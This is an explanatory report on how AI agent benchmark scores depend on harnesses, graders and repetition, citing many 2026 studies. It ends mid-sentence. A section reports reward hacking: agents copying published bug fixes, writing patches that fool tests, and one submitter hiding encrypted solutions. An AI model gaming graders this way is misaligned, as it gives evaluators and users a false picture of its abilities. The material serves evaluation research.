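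Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the transcripts for recurring problems, some of which were software faults. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful, so some models lost points for explaining why they had abstained. One harness for tau-bench included actual benchmark tasks among its worked examples, and the team discarded its results. A measured harness effect can therefore reflect bugs and leaked answers as well as the quality of the harness's design.

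In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested predictions registered before the data existed. GAIA consists of questions that require searching the web, reading files and calculating. Five models attempted 139 of these questions in three harnesses, with three attempts planned for each question. The simplest harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a complete plan before it starts. The largest gap in scores between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two difficulty levels.

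The 28-point gap leaves out runs broken by a software defect. When Starace counted them as failures, the gap fell to 14 points, because the defect mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. The harnesses also had different tools, although the registered plan called for identical ones. ReAct had a browser, while the other two had a web-search tool and a text editor. The 28 points are a legitimate difference between complete harnesses, but they can't be attributed to planning.

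Epoch AI reported that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 coding tasks, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximum differences for models from 2025, so they may not reflect the usual effect of switching harnesses.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro need more caution. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) reports 45.9 percent in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Both numbers come from a leaderboard page published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and the citation does not establish who ran the Claude Code evaluation. Another published run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored about 50 percent, which would make the difference between harnesses about four points instead of nine and a half.

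A short calculation shows how much this matters. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks. If two systems each solve about half, and each score comes from a separate sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{731} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{731}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about five points either way. A gap of 9.5 points is well clear of zero, and a gap of four is not. The two results for Claude Code also differ from each other by about five points, so an unreported detail of the set-up may have mattered as much as the choice of harness.

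### Experiments that found small average gaps

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its developer's own harness. On 80 tasks kept private so they would stay out of training data, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8 percent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent in deepagents, a harness that works with models from any company. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 percent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 percent in deepagents.

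The differences are close to one point, but the 95 percent interval for Opus runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 in favour of Anthropic's harness. The experiment therefore failed to find an average advantage, which is weaker than showing that none exists. Its average also conceals two large differences in opposite directions. On 61 repository tasks, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points, and on 19 programming-contest problems it led by 23.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, they nearly cancel:

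$$\frac{61}{80}(-9.0) + \frac{19}{80}(+23.7) \approx -1.2$$

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to test. The pattern did not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both harnesses. The 80 tasks also overrepresent those on which Claude and GPT had different outcomes. In a screening run with each model in its native harness, this happened on 24 of 256 tasks, or 9 percent. All 24 went into the final set, where they made up 30 percent.

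In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, while the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per solved task differed about 40-fold. The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode often ran out of time. Pass rates don't show these differences, which matter to whoever has to check the work. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which probably made them more alike than they are in normal use.

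Neither experiment compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one, a control that *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) treats as essential. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness reversed the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks. Repeating a run with nothing changed also reversed 13 percent, and changing the model reversed 26 percent. Each harness came first with two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh.

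Liu and Han then ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval of about one point either way. Some pairs of model and harness still stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when its reply hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

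### Large gaps inside small averages

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest crossed experiment. Its main comparison covers three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task, for a total of 35,472 scheduled attempts. All three models have open weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

Some of the gaps between harnesses are too large to be due to chance. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 in Codex and 12.7 in Pi. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office workflows spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and about 12 in both Codex and Pi. On VitaBench, where agents handle service requests, however, MiniMax M3 scored between 45.1 and 51.0 in all four harnesses.

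The researchers also measured how often an attempt ended normally and left something the grader could read, correct or not. Kimi did this on 100 percent of its ClawMark attempts in Codex but scored 12. In OpenCode, it did this on 88 percent and scored 70. A harness can run without visible errors while the agent accomplishes very little.

*When Agents Fail* calculates the interaction for these completion rates with the same formula as above. Kimi in Codex scored 17.6 points below expectation on a set of 45 SWE-bench tasks and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. Its interaction averaged 0.1 points over all six benchmarks, so someone who read only the average would conclude that Kimi and Codex have no particular effect on each other.

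*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more harnesses and models, running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, but ran each combination only once. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen on these tasks, but Liu and Han found it the worst of three for the same model on code repair, so neither result would help someone choose a harness for the other kind of work.

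*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the harness had a negligible average effect on whether models gave safe answers, but changed one model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how bad the weaker harness is. HAL's largest gaps were between a generalist harness and one with specialised tools for the tasks. Sometimes the only weakness is in how the harness connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the tests, and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Experiments that compare finished, properly connected harnesses mostly find smaller gaps.

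*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* makes the strongest claim for the harness, arguing that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. The paper tests this by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. The average variance of a model's scores across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models within a harness.

The experiment's design helped produce this ratio. The three models were close together on a public leaderboard, so there was little difference between them to measure. The weakest harness deliberately had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history, while the strongest had all three. *MedicalHarness* points out that both averages in such a ratio include the interaction between model and harness. Separating the terms in the published table attributes about 88 percent of the variance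 to the harness effect, 10 percent to the interaction and 3 percent to the model effect. The result therefore mostly shows that a full set of features beats a bare loop. The experiment also found six reversals in the models' ranking, but each involves at least one gap of 2.5 points or less.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a different selection and finds the opposite. It fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, allowing for the difficulty of each. The difference between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst harness. The analysis has no interaction term, so it can't detect a harness that suits one model and hurts another.

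Zhang, Xu and colleagues say their claim would be refuted by a crossed experiment on long tasks in which scores vary more between comparable models than between harnesses. Li and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 come close to this. Across four harnesses, the average variance between the two models is about 1.5 times the average variance between harnesses. This is weak evidence because it comes from two models and single runs, but it counts against treating the harness as generally the larger influence.

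How much the harness affects the score also depends on the type of task. Long tasks fill the model's context window, and the harness controls what stays in it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports large gains from better handling of old material when context was limited. When context was effectively unlimited, the harnesses scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. This may be why the choice of harness changes scores so much on LOCA-Bench and so little on short repairs.

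Finally, many of the experiments are too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree reveal which is better. If d is the share of such tasks and n the number of tasks, the standard error of a small difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

In Arjmandi's comparison with Opus 4.8, the harnesses disagreed in 36 of about 160 pairs of runs, so d is about 0.22. With one attempt at each of 80 tasks, the interval would be about 10 points either way, compared with more than 15 without the pairing. The second attempt at each task narrowed the interval to roughly nine points either way. With GPT-5.5, the harnesses disagreed in only 20 pairs, so the interval was about six points either way. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval from nine points to three would take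 nine times as many tasks, or about 720.

Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, which is too few to determine whether a harness adds five points to a score. Liu and Han calculate that with their 45 hard tasks, even a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a five-point difference 80% of the time. A study with a few dozen tasks can therefore find no significant difference between harnesses even when the effect is large enough that most buyers would care about it.

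### Whether better models need less harness

Many engineers expect harnesses to matter less as models improve, because a capable model can manage its own tools and recover from its own mistakes. The data from Yao and colleagues seem to support this. Across their ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Liu and Han found something similar with the strongest model they tested. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 did almost equally well in Claude Code after they removed either its file-editing tools or its command line.

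Starace had registered the same expectation, but the data contradicted it. Once the broken runs were excluded, Opus 4.7 gained more from an elaborate harness on the harder GAIA questions than the smaller Claude models did. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points across four harnesses and GPT-6 Astra's by 11. The score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by far the weakest of the five models on that benchmark, varied by only six.

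The effect of the harness probably depends partly on how hard the benchmark is for the model, because a harness can change a result only on tasks the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. DeepSeek solved between 3 and 10 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so there were few on which a harness could make a difference. On the easier TUA-Bench, where it scored above 50 percent, its score varied by almost 11 points. Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95 percent of Liu and Han's larger task set in every harness, which left little room for improvement. The harness will therefore look unimportant on a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered, but the difference may reappear on a harder one. A stricter pass mark can also reveal it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and that average varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit changed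 by nine points.

The transcripts suggest that a model's particular habits matter as well as its general strength. Pi puts no default time limit on commands, so one hung command can stop the whole job. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image and started the editing program GIMP without instructing it to quit. In Pi, the command never returned, and the attempt sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. In another harness, openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes. Kimi then identified the problem, checked the image and passed.

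GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, so it had less need of the missing feature, and Pi was its best harness on two of the three benchmarks. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to errors and found that the model started 180 of them without prompting from the harness. Models can evidently do most of their own repairs if the harness shows them that something has failed. Better models may well not need reminders and planning stages, but they will still need the harness to pass on error messages.

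### Choosing between a standard and a native harness

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Tuning a harness for each model makes it hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the harness, and the evaluator may be tempted to keep adjusting until the score looks good.

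A standard harness can still favour one model, as in the reversal between OpenHands and Pi. Even the interface between the harness and the model may lower a score. Epoch AI quotes MiniMax, a Chinese developer, as reporting that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through the common one that many harnesses use. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

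Native harnesses avoid some of these handicaps and are closer to what customers use, but they are not reliably the best choice for the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by eight points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra and trailed the leader by two to five points. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps could easily reverse. These results and Arjmandi's give little reason to assume that a developer's own harness gets the best performance from its model.

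Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept comparisons that use one harness for every model, or a crossed experiment that reports how scores and rankings change across harnesses. Either way, they want evaluators to publish a "harness card" that lists the harness's tools, budgets, retry rules, checks and permissions, and explains how it handles long histories. Their case for disclosure holds even if they are wrong about the size of the harness effect, because one large interaction between model and harness can reverse a ranking.

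The most informative affordable way to compare models is probably to run each one in two standard harnesses of different kinds, such as a minimal one and a full-featured one, and to repeat each run at least once. If the same model leads in both, the result is much less likely to depend on the harness. Someone evaluating a product should run the native harness as customers receive it and report the score as a result for the model and harness together. The obstacle to using two harnesses is cost, because comparing two models with one repeat takes eight runs instead of two, and some runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online Mind2Web tests because they estimated that the evaluations would cost about $20,000.

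## The grader: when a pass is not a success

A grader's mistakes cause errors in the score, so an agent can do a job correctly in a suitable harness and still get the wrong mark. In HAL's tests, for example, models lost points for explaining why they had left an answer blank.

### Four kinds of grader

Benchmarks use automated tests, rubrics, AI judges and human experts, often in combination.

| Grader | What it examines | Where the cost falls | How it errs |
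|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | How the finished code behaves, or the final state of the environment | Writing the tests; running them again is cheap | Rejects valid solutions its authors did not foresee; accepts wrong ones in cases the tests don't cover |
| Rubric | Only the qualities on its list | Expert time to write the criteria, then a person or a model to apply them | Misses faults nobody listed; fails good work over a badly worded criterion |
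| AI judge | Whatever text, images and files the model can open | A model call, or a whole agent run, for each verdict | Overlooks faults it cannot inspect; may repeat the same mistake every time |
| Human expert | The finished work, as a client or colleague would see it | Professional time for every verdict | Disagrees with other experts; may recognise whose work it is |

An AI judge now usually applies the rubric. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes a test in which agents answer questions about code repositories. It has 124 tasks and 1,306 criteria, or about ten and a half per task, and an answer must meet all of its criteria to pass, so small judging errors add up. If the judge wrongly failed a random 1 percent of the criteria that answers met, about 10 percent of flawless answers would fail (0.99^10.5 ≈ 0.90). The firm reworded 127 criteria to get more consistent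 verdicts, and its judge votes five times on each criterion. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. A false failure is a correct solution that it rejects. If t is the true success rate, a the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and b the share of correct attempts that it rejects, the reported score is

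$$s = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a$$

Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro pass wrong patches and fail correct ones. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, collected attempts by ten model configurations, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. According to the news site VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 percent of wrong patches and DeepSWE's accepted 0.3 percent. Vaughan's *DeepSWE and the End of Benchmark Saturation* reports false-failure rates of 23.9 percent for SWE-bench Pro and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE.

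Suppose an agent correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks. With SWE-bench Pro's error rates, an average of 45.7 of the 60 correct patches would pass, along with 3.4 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of 49 percent. With DeepSWE's rates, the same agent would score 59 percent. The errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores. On SWE-bench Pro, each additional percentage point of tasks solved would raise the score by only 0.68 points (one minus the two error rates), so a real lead of ten points would appear as a lead of about seven.

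Much of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from their design. SWE-bench Pro inherited tests that developers had written for one particular fix, while DeepSWE's tests are meant to check what a program does, not how it was built. But Datacurve was grading a competitor's benchmark as well as its own, and it used an AI model as the judge, which also made errors. Vaughan also notes that the rates are based on few disagreements among 735 judged attempts. Those attempts cover so few tasks that a handful of bad tasks could change the rates a lot.

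The SWE-bench Pro rates can't hold for every agent either. If the tests rejected 23.9 percent of all correct patches, a perfect agent would score 76 percent, but the best published score on the same tasks was already 80.3. The sample may have contained too many bad tasks. Some agents may also write the exact solution the tests expect more often than a capable programmer who hadn't seen it would. OpenAI found signs of this on an older benchmark.

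### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asked for better diagrams of Python code, but the tests failed any patch that lacked a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in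 the description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to these tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent, and nearly as large as the 19-point gap between the best score and 100.

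The audit also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some original fixes, at times word for word. Bad tests increase the effect of contamination, because a test that accepts only one arbitrary name favours a model that has seen the name. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

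OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while engineers, with five working separately on each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agent-assisted researchers in 4.1 percent. Such faults are easy to miss because a false pass looks like any other success, whereas a false failure leaves a puzzling transcript to investigate.

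### Agents that look up the answer

Some false passes come from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a pass without showing the ability that the task is meant to measure. Benchmarks built from old software bugs are especially exposed to it because the fixes are already public. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and trains its own coding models, measured the effect. Cursor ran the same configurations under standard conditions and then under strict ones that closed off the places where agents had been finding published fixes. These are some of its results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

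| Configuration | Standard conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8's apparent lead over its predecessor shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, and Composer went from level with GPT-5.4 to almost four points behind. Scores fell further on SWE-bench Pro, from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Composer, while Opus 4.6 again lost less than a point. The Composer result is easier to believe because Cursor had little to gain from publishing it.

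An AI auditor also read Opus 4.8's transcripts on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63 percent of its successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Under strict conditions, the model scored 73 percent. It would have scored about 32 percent if it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, so it could evidently solve most of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another leading model, which had passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions. With the source blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

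Cursor's gap reflects the test conditions as well as reward hacking. The strict conditions blocked most of the web, including documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult, and losing that access may explain some of the drop. Jain also found that agents tried to look up answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so a different prompt would have changed the gap.

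In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for solution contamination, where an agent finds information about the answer that it was not supposed to have, and grader gaming, where an agent's work satisfies the grader without doing the task. CAISI used an AI tool for the search and had people confirm each successful case. These were rare on most benchmarks. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed two after finding newer versions of the code, and o4-mini passed five with patches that suited the tests but did not properly fix the fault. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found published answers three times and o3 once. Attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, but no guess worked.

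Cursor's results suggest that the problem has grown since then, although Jain found smaller gaps for GPT models than for the newest Claude models. CAISI had warned that more capable models might become better at finding ways to cheat.

CAISI defines cheating as violating the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. A benchmark score is supposed to predict performance on new problems, which have no published answers, so copying an existing bug fix counts as cheating even though a programmer would be sensible to use it. CAISI adds that accepting such passes is unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

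### Voiding the pass

Terminal-Bench now scores a reward-hacked attempt as zero. Submitters must supply the transcript of every passing attempt. An AI judge reviews them all, and submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers treat cheating by the submitter as a separate and worse offence, and remove the whole submission. One company, for example, had extended the time limits and later hid encrypted solutions inside its agent.

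Artificial Analysis applies the same rule when it runs Terminal-Bench 4.1. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5 working in Claude Code, compares each passing transcript with the task, the tests and the reference solution. It voids the pass if the agent interfered with the grading, obtained the solution or expected output elsewhere, or submitted a value it never computed. The agent may install software, read documentation, and search for the answer unsuccessfully, provided it then works the answer out. For its version of FrontierCode, the firm uses a rule-based scanner that voids the clearest cases and sends doubtful ones to Claude Opus 5.5. The firm also publishes the share of attempts that passed and were then voided, so readers can see how much these lower a score.

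Voiding a pass and blocking access to the answer can produce very different scores. If Cursor had voided every pass that its auditor flagged, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32 percent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 73 percent when it had no access to the published fixes. The lower score reflects what the agent did when it could use those fixes. Blocking is the better method for estimating what a model can do on new work, but it is impractical on tasks that need the open internet.

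### AI judges against human judges

Tests are of little use for grading a floor plan or an animated advertisement, so the Remote Labor Index uses human graders. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, has them mark each deliverable on a three-point scale, and the top two marks count towards the automation rate. Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace them.

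The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI system's work. The researchers set its pass threshold using four older systems, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3 percent according to human reviewers. They then ran the judge on two newer models without changing the threshold. For GPT-5.5, the human reviewers' rate was 6.3 percent and the judge's was 17.9 percent, 2.9 times as high. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 8.3 percent and 18.8 percent, so the judge's was 2.3 times as high.

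The judge's ranking of the systems matched the human reviewers' much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The judge placed both new models well above the old ones. However, the test covered only a few systems, and the judge scored the two new models less than a point apart, while the reviewers found a gap of two points.

The judge had matched the human rate on the older systems because the researchers tuned it to do so, but the match did not hold for better work. They attribute the failure to the skills judging requires. A judge has to open GPT-5.5's 3D model of a redesigned bathroom in professional software and look at the geometry to see that the attractive picture submitted with it did not come from the model. Current agents are weak at operating such software, so the judge misses the same things as the agent that did the work. Newer models may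 also produce files that look finished at a glance, which would explain why the inflation appeared only with them.

The gap is smaller for office documents, which are easier to inspect. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. An AI judge can be good enough to rank systems, but its pass rates shouldn't be read as the share of work a client would accept unless people have recently checked those rates on systems of the same generation.

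### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Even correct tests check only how code behaves, and a software project can refuse a patch for other reasons. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis used those that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing who or what had written it, and they gave a reason for each refusal.

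METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would count as 50 percent. After this correction, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

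Some of the rejected patches were false passes in the ordinary sense, because they did not fix the problem or they broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR found few false failures. The maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. That is far fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a model kept failing, and METR's sample was small.

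The agents had one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after review. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems, and it doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The models are also more than a year old. METR's evidence that the gap was widening over time is weak. When it included only the models that were the best at their release, the estimated widening fell from 9.6 points a year to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. Even so, the study makes it hard to treat a score of 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified as 60 percent of issues resolved.

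FrontierCode builds the maintainer's decision into the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking criteria, or blockers, which can reduce a score to zero, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that clears every blocker earns a weighted share of the points. In Artificial Analysis' version, that share is between 70 and 100 percent, depending on the non-blockers.

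A model may adapt the automated tests to the names the agent chose, so that a valid solution does not fail just because its names differ. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair cannot have detected the fault. Other checks limit how much of the project the patch may change. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They also tested their own criteria by submitting deliberately bad solutions to see whether they passed and unusual but valid ones to see whether they failed.

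One task shows how strict the rule can be. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would have seen the same output, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment.

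FrontierCode's low scores therefore combine incorrect code with code that one maintainer would reject. At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81 percent lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but they describe it as the rate of false passes in one place and of all misclassifications in another. They keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

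### What repair fixes and what it leaves

Benchmark makers reply that they are repairing their graders, and the repairs are substantial. Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Their 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, and the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The most common defects were faults in the grading software or test environment (247 tasks) and requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions omitted (141). To check each rewritten instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original solution wrote code from the new text alone, and that code had to pass the hidden tests. Agents can no longer reach the internet during a run, and the grader applies each patch to a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing else that the agent changed can affect the result.

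On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 99.4 percent, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2. Much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty had evidently come from its defects, although the older scores are not directly comparable because the models have also improved. The result was similar when the organisers of Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that no task remained unsolved afterwards. Dan and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still useful for weaker systems and offer a subset of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent. The subset separates most of the systems, but the top system has almost no room to improve on it.

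Benchmarks also need continuous repair. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight for version 4.0, and its version numbers now show what evaluators must redo after a change. If the first number changes, they must rerun the agents, but if only the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved results. Without such a record, readers could think a score rose because the model improved when it rose because the grader was corrected.

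False passes are harder to repair than false failures. In SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues counted 34 tasks whose main defect was insufficient tests. They fixed one and discarded the other 33 because their engineers did not write new tests. Other tasks with this defect probably remain. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model try to write wrong patches that would pass, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. It also succeeded on nine of 112 DeepSWE tasks, more than one might expect from Datacurve's false-pass rate of 0.3 percent.

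Datacurve's DeepSWE figure counts how often the tests accepted a wrong patch from an agent that was trying to solve the task, while Rajan's counts the tasks on which a deliberate attack could succeed. When Rajan had a model review 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, it judged only 12 to be wrong. A weakness in the tests has little effect on the scores as long as agents don't exploit it.

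However, stronger models find more of these weaknesses. On the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches that behaved differently from the correct fix on 22 percent of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 58 percent. A grader that was adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next. The Center for AI Safety blocked the leaks it found in its SWE-bench Pro set-up, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that more powerful models may find others.

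Automation could make repair fast enough to keep up. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could pass 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16 percent, without solving them. They propose a loop in which one model attacks a grader and another strengthens it. But in Rajan's results, 62 percent of the new tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed the correct solution, so adding them unchecked would have replaced false passes with false failures. An AI judge was no substitute for running the tests, since 30 of its 61 checkable verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch were mistaken. Running each new test on the correct solution easily catches tests that wrongly fail it, but only where a correct solution exists, which rules out most of the professional work in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

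Better tests don't remove contamination either. The repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks come from the same public repositories and have the same reference solutions, so a model that learned a fix in training can still reproduce it without internet access. The repairs also don't solve the problem METR found, because a patch can pass flawless tests and still be code that the project's maintainers would reject.

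## From attempts to an index: repetition, cost and time

After the grader has marked every attempt, evaluators have to combine several hundred marks into one number. They choose how often to repeat each task, how to average the results, and how to report what the attempts cost. The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is a convenient example because the firm publishes its method in detail. Version 2.1, from November 2026, has 322 tasks in three benchmarks. Each agent attempts every task three times, making 966 attempts.

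### How the index adds up

The index combines 132 code changes from FrontierCode 2.0, the 66 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 124 questions about code repositories from SWE-Atlas-QnA. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, and finally the three benchmark scores:

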